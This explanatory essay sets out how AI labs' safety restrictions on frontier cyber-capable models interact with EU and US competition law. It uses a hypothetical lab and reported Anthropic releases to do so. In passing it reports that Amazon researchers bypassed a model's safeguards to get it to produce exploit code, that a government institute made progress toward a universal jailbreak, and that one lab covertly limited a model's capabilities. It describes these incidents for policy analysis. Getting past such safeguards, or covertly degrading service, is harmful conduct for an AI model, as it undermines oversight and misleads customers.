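# AI safety restrictions and competition law

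## Safety restrictions, market power and the laws that apply

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often limit who may use their most capable models, and on what terms. They usually cite safety. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the person repairing them. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what powerful firms may do to their rivals. Safety restrictions can raise questions under this law when a company closes off a model that its competitors depend on.

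In a hypothetical case, a lab named Arden trains a model that finds weaknesses in software and writes working code to exploit them. Forty security firms pay to use the model in scanning products that they sell to hospitals and banks. One of these firms, Kestrel, is small and has no model of its own. Arden also sells its own scanner, Arden Guard, to the same hospitals and banks. Arden then discovers that someone with a stolen company identity has used the model to break into a water utility. Within a week, it closes the model to all outsiders, citing the risk of further attacks, but continues to use it in Arden Guard.

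The closure may well prevent attacks. Guard scans only systems whose owners have signed up, and it gives them a list of repairs without the attack code, so keeping Guard running does not give intruders what the open model gave them. Even if the closure prevents attacks, it may also ruin Kestrel, whose scanner now misses flaws that Guard catches and whose hospital customers switch at their next renewal. Arden's engineers may have acted out of real fear while its sales staff were delighted. Arden may also have wanted the forty firms gone anyway and used the break-in as an excuse, which lawyers call a pretext. Arden could have taken a middle course, vetted access, which would have let Kestrel keep the model if it passed identity checks and accepted monitoring. Much of the law depends on factual questions such as whether those checks would have stopped an intruder with a stolen identity.

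The nearest real counterpart is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Claude Mythos Preview model only to chosen partners. Madhavi Singh objected in ProMarket, a competition-policy outlet, that the group included the large security company CrowdStrike but left out smaller ones.

### What a lab can withhold

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it without the developer's knowledge. If Arden published a model's weights, it could never take them back. Most leading labs keep the weights of their best models private, for both commercial and safety reasons.

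Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples to change what it does. Vipra and Korinek (2023) describe it in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* as the usual way to adapt a general model to a particular task. Kestrel might fine-tune Arden's model on the software inside hospital equipment. Someone else might fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests for help with crimes. For this reason, a lab may sell access to a model but forbid customers to fine-tune it.

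Most customers get access only through an application programming interface (API), without the weights or the freedom to retrain the model as they choose. Kestrel's software sends a request to Arden's servers and receives the answer. Arden can monitor the requests, limit their number, or end the service, which makes API access by far the easiest form of release to police. It also means that Kestrel depends on Arden for every answer. Labs also worry about distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers through the API and trains another model on them. A ban on distillation can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and it also protects the lab from a cheaper competitor.

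A lab can hold back a rival without cutting off its access. Besanson and Celani (2026), writing about the "inference bottleneck" (inference is the running of a trained model), expect exclusion to work less through prices than through the quality and terms of service. Rivals might get slower answers, tighter limits on input length or fewer features. The essay also describes "open early / closed late", a pattern enforcement officials have warned about, in which a provider is generous until developers have built their products around its service and then tightens access. Outsiders may find it hard to detect when a provider treats rivals worse. The Decoder reported in *The AI industry's platform trap* that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it at first reduced the model's performance without notice for customers building their own AI, and agreed to tell them only after complaints.

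### When shutting out rivals pays

In competition law, foreclosure is conduct that hinders or removes rivals' access to customers or inputs and so weakens competition. Losing a supplier does not by itself amount to foreclosure, because firms often lose suppliers and find others.

In the invented case, whether Arden profits from closing the model depends on whether the forty firms can buy an equally good one elsewhere. Suppose each firm pays Arden €250,000 a year, so that closing the model costs Arden €10 million in fees. If the firms have no alternative, and the customers they lose bring Arden Guard an extra €30 million in profit, Arden gains €20 million even if the closure prevents no attacks. If another lab sells an equally good model, the firms switch to it, Guard gains almost nothing, and Arden loses about €10 million. A lab that closes a model at a loss probably has a real safety concern,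 although it may also want to prevent a distilled copy from undercutting it in later years.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this trade-off formally. In the model, a lab serves its rivals worse than itself when the sales it captures are worth more than the API fees it loses. The incentive to do so grows with the lab's profit margin on its own product and with the share of the product's quality that comes from the AI model. It shrinks as the API price rises and as rivals become more willing to leave. When a lab withholds an entire model, its gain also depends on the gap in ability between that model and the best one on open sale, and on the fraction of paying customers shut out. The gain rises with each of these two quantities, provided the other is above zero.

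Besanson adds that ordinary competition does not erode this gain for as long as the lab chooses to withhold its AI model. That conclusion looks too strong, because Besanson's economic model includes only one lab, and a second lab openly selling an equally capable product would end the advantage early. The mathematics also describes only a motive. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool over competing tools built on the same API, and accepts that limiting a release to partners can leave society better off when the withheld ability could harm outsiders.

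In practice, the deciding factor is market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. There is reason to expect some market power in AI. Vipra and Korinek point out that training a leading model costs a great deal and running it for one more customer costs very little, which favours a few large producers. They warn that those producers could extend their power into the products built on their models. They also see a possible benefit in weaker competition, because a lab under less pressure may rush less and spend more on safety.

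The market shares are high. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* (Brookings, 2026) reports figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic at 40% of business spending on general-purpose language models at the end of 2025, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. But it concluded that a refusal by any one of the three might well fail, because in March 2026 developers could turn to the other two or to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Shares of the whole market can also understate a company's power. Arden might sell only a tenth of all AI services and still be the only source of a model that finds a certain class of flaw, which is the market that matters to Kestrel.

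### Four bodies of law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's rule on powerful firms acting alone. It applies only to dominant firms, those with enough market power to act largely independently of rivals and customers, and forbids them to abuse that position. Its examples of abuse include limiting "production, markets or technical development" in ways that harm consumers and giving trading partners unequal terms for equivalent deals. Dominance itself is lawful, and some conduct that would otherwise be an abuse is lawful if the firm proves an objective justification, meaning a reason for which the conduct is necessary and proportionate. The European Commission (the EU's executive) and national authorities enforce the article, and injured firms can sue in national courts.

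Agreements between firms come under Article 101 TFEU in Europe and Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 in the United States. Both apply to firms of any size, but only when at least two act together. Article 101 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, although Article 101(3) exempts those that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Section 1 covers price fixing, market division and group boycotts, and Singh argues that it can also cover exchanges of information. Arden's closure falls outside both provisions because Arden made that decision alone, but they would apply if it had agreed with two other labs that none of them would serve Kestrel. American officials have not yet decided how to treat cooperation on safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust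 Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said in September 2026 that enforcers needed to hear more about such plans before judging them.

In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers firms acting alone. It forbids monopolising a market or attempting to, which means winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting others out. A firm may lawfully grow large by selling something better. American courts are reluctant to make even a monopolist deal with its competitors. Brookings thought existing law was unlikely to help an app developer whose supplier cuts it off, and that protecting such developers would require a new statute.

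The fourth law is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which binds gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated under it. Their duties are in Articles 5, 6 and 7, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act's first review, and include opening some services to competitors. The Commission does not have to prove dominance or an effect on competition, so a case can move faster than one under Article 102. The duties attach to a fixed list of "core platform services", including operating systems, app stores, search engines and messaging. Generative AI was not listed separately in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press's *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act*, so the Act reaches AI mainly through companies that are gatekeepers for other services. ChatGPT may become an exception. In July 2026 the Commission said its designation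 was possible after ChatGPT reported user numbers above the Act's thresholds, according to a Eunews report quoted in PinMeTo's *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper*. Arden, with forty business customers, would be far below those thresholds.

### Why the precedents concern phones and app stores

Disputes over access arise only when a firm has lasting market power and competitors have built on its product. Operating systems, search engines and app stores have met both conditions for decades. Brookings notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple have all been accused of favouring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. Europe's 2025 Android Auto judgment concerned an app that Google kept off its in-car system, and the European Commission's July 2026 Android decision concerned a phone operating system. AI labs, by contrast, have sold access to powerful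 models for only a few years, and their customers have usually been able to go to another lab.

These older cases are an imperfect guide to AI. A phone maker that blocks an app on security grounds is mostly protecting the phone's owner, who chose the phone and can judge whether the security is worth losing the app. An AI safety restriction can also protect third parties, such as the water utility in the invented case, which never bought anything from Arden. A court that borrows from the phone cases will have to decide how much weight to give the safety of these third parties.

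As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any court appears to have ruled on whether an AI lab may deny competitors access to a model for safety reasons. Regulators have focused on other issues. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes American inquiries into the chip designer Arm and into chip maker Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

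The closest decision concerns WhatsApp. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, announced a ban on rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users, which left only its own assistant, Meta AI. In March 2026 it readmitted them for a fee. On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms while it investigates Meta under Article 102 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission found that "at first sight" Meta was dominant in consumer messaging and had refused access to infrastructure previously open to others, and that the fee amounted to the same ban. Executive Vice-President Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). In the full decision, published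 in October, the Commission rejected an argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta's iterim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Arden had also opened its model to others before closing it, so the reasoning about previously open infrastructure could matter to a lab. But the order is provisional, and it rests on the reach of a messaging service. Strain on a company's systems is also a different kind of reason for restricting access than a break-in at a water utility, and the Commission has not yet dealt with a lab that has evidence of such a break-in.

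American courts have come no closer to deciding what one lab may withhold by itself. Four subscribers filed a proposed class action in the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, so the case concerns joint conduct and would not settle that question. A federal judge in California has dismissed an antitrust claim that ChatGPT users brought against Microsoft, but according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, that dispute was about whether Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing.

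## What labs restrict and which risks that reduces

Whichever law applies, a lab that defends a restriction on safety grounds has to show what harm the restriction prevents. Both that harm and the commercial benefit to the lab differ between restrictions on weights, fine-tuning and API access.

### Withholding weights

Labs withhold weights mainly because nobody can undo their publication. A developer that hosts a model can keep improving its safeguards or withdraw it. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can do neither with a copy that someone has downloaded. Users also alter copies and share them, so safety tests of the original are a poor guide to the versions that later circulate.

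Keeping a model's weights private does nothing to prevent misuse through the API, and it stops working if someone steals the weights. It also cannot stop another lab from training an equally capable model and publishing its weights.

A lab that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. But this doesn't show how long the lab should wait, and a lab that profits from secrecy could give the same reason every year.

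The profit from withholding weights can be large. If Arden published its weights, any cloud company could sell access to the model, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it. Kestrel could run the model on its own machines instead of depending on Arden. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, but they accept that open weights let users keep their data private, adapt a model to neglected languages and audit it independently. They also list lower barriers to entry and less dependence on a few providers as benefits, and a competition authority would probably agree.

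### Limiting fine-tuning

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this is true of closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as well as of open ones. A lab can refuse to offer fine-tuning or offer it only for weaker models. It can also do the training on its own servers, where it can screen the customer's examples and test the altered model before anyone uses it. Toh and Jain note that a provider can detect and shut down an attack made through such a service, which is impossible once the weights are public.

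A ban on fine-tuning does not stop people from jailbreaking a model, which means wording requests to get around its safeguards, or from fine-tuning an open-weight model instead. However, the lab can lift the ban at any time, and it can delete an altered model that it hosts.

A ban on fine-tuning would hurt specialised customers most. Kestrel could no longer adapt Arden's model to the software inside hospital equipment, while Arden's engineers could still fine-tune it for Arden Guard. Screening the training examples would be less restrictive than a ban, but it would reveal them to Arden, and they may be the most valuable thing Kestrel owns. An independent company could do the screening instead, at some extra cost.

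### Limiting API access

API limits are meant to stop people from misusing a model that the lab itself runs. A lab can set them by user, by purpose or by capability, and Anthropic does all three.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out how the company vets users who want help with security work that its ordinary safeguards would block. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers:

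| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, longer at present because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

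Individuals may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations seeking the upper tiers must confirm that they use company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

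Identity checks work best against strangers and much less well against a dishonest employee of an approved firm or an intruder who has taken over the firm's account, as in the hypothetical break-in at the water utility. The rules on devices and logins address the stolen account, so a lab in Arden's position would have to explain why such rules were not enough.

Vetted applicants also face limits on what they can use the model for. Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic takes applications for services in which the firm's staff use the model and hand over a finished report, and for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

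Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these limits exist because the danger is greatest when a user can access and steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. This is sensible as engineering, but the limits fall mainly on companies that sell security products, and Anthropic also sells one, a code scanner called Claude Security. A firm in Kestrel's position would have to describe its product and users to a competitor and wait for permission.

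Capability limits leave the model open to everyone but block part of what it can do. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

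At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so a firm that works only on security might be blocked all day. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

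Labs need records to catch violations of their restrictions. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, and says it uses the data only for safety and logs every time a person views it. A customer that competes with Anthropic has to trust that promise, because Anthropic could learn from the records how the customer's product works.

A lab can tighten or loosen API limits within hours. On 12 June 2026, new US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut the model off for everyone the same day. A lab that closes access in an emergency can therefore reopen it once it has a better safeguard, and a blanket closure needs more justification the longer it lasts.

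Customers can contest a limit only if they know about it. A developer who ran into Fable 5's hidden limits at launch would probably have concluded that the model was bad at the task. Researchers who learned of the limits accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

A lab's power to choose who can use its models has commercial value, even when the lab uses that power carefully. OpenAI runs its own trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage among security companies, alongside talent, data and infrastructure.

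### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to the danger from tools people already have. Suppose intruders using existing tools would break into 100 systems a year, and 130 if Arden reopened its model to everyone. The marginal risk of reopening is then 30 break-ins a year. If another lab publishes an equally good model, break-ins rise to about 130 whatever Arden does, and the marginal risk of reopening falls to nearly zero.

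An ability can be dangerous even when its marginal risk is low. In the example, the world has become more dangerous, and Arden can do less about it. If many labs use this measure and each compares its own model with the latest release elsewhere, each can call its contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

Anthropic uses a similar idea, which it calls uplift: help that a malicious person could use to cause serious harm and could not get elsewhere. It applied this idea to the incident behind the June export controls, in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By that account,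 the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. A safeguard added under political pressure may therefore block harmless requests while preventing very little harm.

Labs were arguing about marginal risk long before any model could break into a computer. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity, and complained that other researchers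 could not check its results. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

So a rough substitute for the withheld model existed after six months. The lack of misuse doesn't settle who was right, because the danger may have been exaggerated or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI probably didn't withhold GPT-2 to exclude competitors, since it sold no product built on the model and had few customers to win by keeping others out, but labs that withhold models now have much more to gain from doing so.

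How long withholding can help depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January. For cybersecurity, AISI put the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The groups used different tests, so their figures cannot show whether the gap is still closing.

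The safety case for withholding a model therefore weakens as free models catch up. Arden's case might be strong in April but weak by the following January.

While no open model matches Arden's, keeping that model closed denies its abilities to both attackers and Arden's competitor Kestrel. Once an equally capable model is free to download, keeping Arden's closed protects few victims and does Kestrel little harm. The safety case for closure and Arden's market power therefore tend to rise and fall together, so a regulator cannot treat strong evidence of one as evidence against the other. One can be strong while the other is weak mainly when attackers and defenders need different skills from the model.

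### Who got Claude Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It also said it still needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

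The company's eleven named outside partners were the three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The company also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Several of the named partners sell security products, which prompted Singh's antitrust objection.

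Partners could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Partners agreed to share their findings with one another as far as they could. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had loosened its confidentiality rules to let partners also share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

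An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Repairs had not kept up. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of that severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The update also said that no company, including Anthropic, had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release.

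On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and repeated that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release.

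Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and declared those safeguards robust enough. It said it had been improving them for months, so the two statements may be consistent if the last tests finished that week. But an outsider reading the first statement would not have known that the second was days away. A lab's own forecast of how long a restriction must last gives a regulator little useful information.

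Anthropic also released the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, at first only to Glasswing partners. Both versions cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The export controls interrupted access to both until the end of June. In August Anthropic began running Claude Security on Mythos 5. In October it opened its verification programme to models of this class and moved the Glasswing partners into the top tier.

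### How large the jump was

Much of the evidence for the April restriction came from Anthropic, or from partners using a model that few others could test. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who found the announcement overhyped and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. AISI, a British government body, was able to test it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued progress on short hacking challenges and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

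The broadest outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting one, which means writing code that uses the flaw to break in or take control.

Epoch AI found a jump in models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on some older tests.

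The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. In 21 notable organisations, recorded high- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun to search much harder, using credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE said even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

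By contrast, Anthropic reported in its May update that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This is more useful than a raw count because it compares two models within the same organisation, but it doesn't show whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

If the jump was mainly in exploitation, Anthropic had a stronger reason to withhold exploit writing than flaw finding, and a firm like Kestrel mostly needs flaw finding. The two skills are hard to separate cleanly. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos raised fewer false alarms partly because it could confirm a flaw was real by writing an exploit for it. A lab can still let the model use both skills but give the customer only the findings, as Claude Security does.

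The safety argument for that design applies to any scanner built the same way, whoever sells it. But when Anthropic moved its own scanner to Mythos 5 in August, it described the versions for partners' products as "coming soon". The delay may have been ordinary engineering, since a company can usually connect its own product faster than someone else's, but a long delay would be harder to explain on safety grounds.

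### Whether restriction makes people safer

Some critics think such restrictions can increase danger. Gomes argues that when users lose access to a monitored service and get no supervised replacement, they turn to unmonitored alternatives, such as foreign providers or models on their own machines. They may also become more dependent on a few cloud companies, which is a particular worry for countries that cannot train models themselves. As indirect evidence, he cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips after the United States restricted their export, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions, but neither measures whether withholding a model led to more attacks. Gomes also expects that monitored access at subsidised prices would keep more users where they can be supervised,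 so he is arguing for vetted access over outright closure.

Another objection is that restricting access leaves out many defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, when it had admitted or was admitting about 200 organisations to its programme. Those left out, such as a small hospital supplier, face the same attackers as the large firms in the programme.

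Supporters of open weights add that defenders can use open models without asking anyone's permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who heads the AI safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated and says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

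Anthropic also defends Glasswing by arguing that, without adequate safeguards in April, a public release would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders still had to check each flaw, write a patch and persuade users to install it. The slow pace of repairs supports this argument. Serious flaws that Mythos found took two weeks to patch on average, not counting the time users then take to install the patch. Giving the people who maintain widely used software a head start can also protect organisations that never get the model, including Kestrel's hospitals.

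A company that writes its own software and gets no access benefits less from the head start, because nobody else scans its code. Anthropic forecast in June that many other labs would have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027, possibly without safeguards. While the company is excluded, it loses months it could have spent finding and repairing flaws in its software.

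## When refusing access can break competition law

Companies can usually choose their customers, so a lab seldom has to justify turning a rival away. It needs safety as a legal defence only if the refusal would otherwise be unlawful. When a lab acts alone, its refusal can break competition law only if it has great market power and the refusal is of a kind the law prohibits. European and American law differ widely on which kinds they prohibit.

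### Whether any lab is dominant

Authorities usually start with market shares. Since 1991 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has normally presumed that a firm with half the market is dominant. Under the Commission's 2009 guidance on exclusionary abuses, dominance is unlikely below 40%. Anthropic's estimated 40% share of business spending on language models is at that threshold. American courts usually expect a larger share, often two-thirds or more, before they infer monopoly power.

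A high market share is weak evidence of dominance if customers can easily switch, and in late 2026 most can. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record score on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind, so the leaders also compete with free models on any task that a leading model could do in the spring. On this evidence, no lab looks dominant in general-purpose models.

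A lab such as Arden, which alone has one dangerous capability for a few months, is harder to judge. Authorities often define a market by asking whether customers would switch if the price rose by 5 to 10%. By that test Arden may be the only supplier in its market, because Kestrel would not switch to a model that misses the flaws its hospitals pay it to find. But market power also has to last. Under the 2009 guidance, that means power over prices for a "significant period of time", and two years is normally enough. An authority might accept less in a fast-moving industry, but six months would be unusually short.

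Claude Mythos shows how quickly a lead can shrink. On Epoch AI's figures, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only about four months at exploiting software flaws. By early November, OpenAI had announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of that skill. A perfect score doesn't prove that the two companies' models are equally good at real attacks. Still, if Anthropic was ever the only company with this ability, that probably lasted only months.

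Short leads can add up to lasting power if the same lab is always first, although the near tie in November suggests that no lab is in that position. A lead of a few months can also do lasting damage, because Kestrel's hospitals may sign long contracts for Arden Guard and stay with it after a second lab has caught up. Such contracts would be evidence of harm to competition between scanners, but they wouldn't by themselves make Arden dominant in models. To find Arden dominant, an authority would need a reason to expect its lead to last, such as repeated failures by other labs to match it.

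Legal cases can also last longer than the competitive lead that gave rise to them. The Commission issued an interim order about eight months after Meta's WhatsApp announcement, and the Android Auto dispute lasted seven years.

### The Bronner conditions

Suppose that a lab is dominant. European courts have long tested outright refusals against *Bronner* (1998), a case about newspapers. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian daily and wanted a much larger competitor, Mediaprint, to deliver it through its nationwide home-delivery network in return for payment. In *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025), its Android Auto judgment, the Court of Justice restated the three conditions that make such a refusal an abuse:

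1. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks for access.
2. The refusal has no objective justification.
3. Access is indispensable to that firm's business, because no real or potential substitute exists.

Bronner lost because he could sell his paper by post and through shops and kiosks, which were worse than home delivery but still substitutes for it. To win, he would also have had to show that nobody with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's could afford to build a second network. Kestrel would have the same problem with substitutes if a weaker model let it stay in business with a worse scanner.

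The Court set a strict test because an order to deal interferes with a firm's property and its freedom to choose its trading partners. It also feared that easy access would discourage investment. Competitors would have less reason to build their own networks, and a dominant firm would invest less if it had to share the profits on request.

When a refusal involves intellectual property, there can be a further condition that it prevents a new product for which there is potential demand. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025) lists this among the conditions from *Magill* (1995), in which the Court considered broadcasters' refusal to license their programme listings to a weekly television guide. A lab might try to invoke this condition by arguing that its weights are trade secrets.

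### Android Auto

Android Auto puts certain phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google launched it in 2015 and gave outside developers templates, ready-made designs that let a category of apps work on the screen without long and costly testing of each one. At the end of 2018, Google offered templates only for media and messaging apps. Its own navigation apps, Google Maps and Waze, also worked on Android Auto, and it had let some outside developers build custom apps without a template.

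In May 2018 Enel X Italia, whose parent group ran over 60% of the charging stations for electric cars in Italy, released an app called JuicePass. Drivers could use it to find and reserve a charging point, start and stop charging, and pay. In September Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying that only media and messaging apps were compatible. Enel asked again in December. In January 2019 Google gave safety and the need to ration the resources that a new template would take as new reasons. Enel complained to the Italian competition authority, the AGCM, the following month.

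Google released a template for trial versions of charging apps in October 2020, during the investigation. The AGCM (2021) still found an abuse, fined Google €102 million and ordered it to finish the template. The authority treated Google Maps and JuicePass as competitors because both helped drivers find charging points, Google Maps could later add booking and payment, and both apps sought the same users and their data.

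The AGCM had applied the strict conditions and thought Enel met them, since drivers cannot safely use an ordinary phone app while driving. Google objected that people kept downloading JuicePass even without Android Auto access. Google lost its first appeal in 2022 and then appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. That court asked the Court of Justice whether access had to be indispensable for Enel's business or only for more convenient use of its app.

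The Court of Justice instead considered whether indispensability mattered at all in such a case. Fahraeus and Preti (2026), in *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, suggest it did so because Enel would probably have lost under *Bronner*, where an inconvenient alternative still counts as an alternative.

On 25 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the indispensability condition applies only to infrastructure that a dominant firm built solely for its own business. Google had built Android Auto with outside apps in mind, and opening it to one more developer would not fundamentally change the business model behind it. The Court also treated the access Google had already given others as evidence of the platform's purpose. Refusing access could therefore break competition law simply because Android Auto would make JuicePass "more attractive to consumers"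 (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23*, 2025).

An authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition by excluding, obstructing or delaying a product that competes, at least potentially, with the dominant firm's own, and that the refusal was not ordinary competition on the merits. The Court requires tangible evidence of the capacity to harm and gives the dominant firm the benefit of any doubt. Enel's growth did not defeat its case, because the app might have grown faster on Android Auto. However, the Court accepted that such growth can be evidence that a refusal was harmless.

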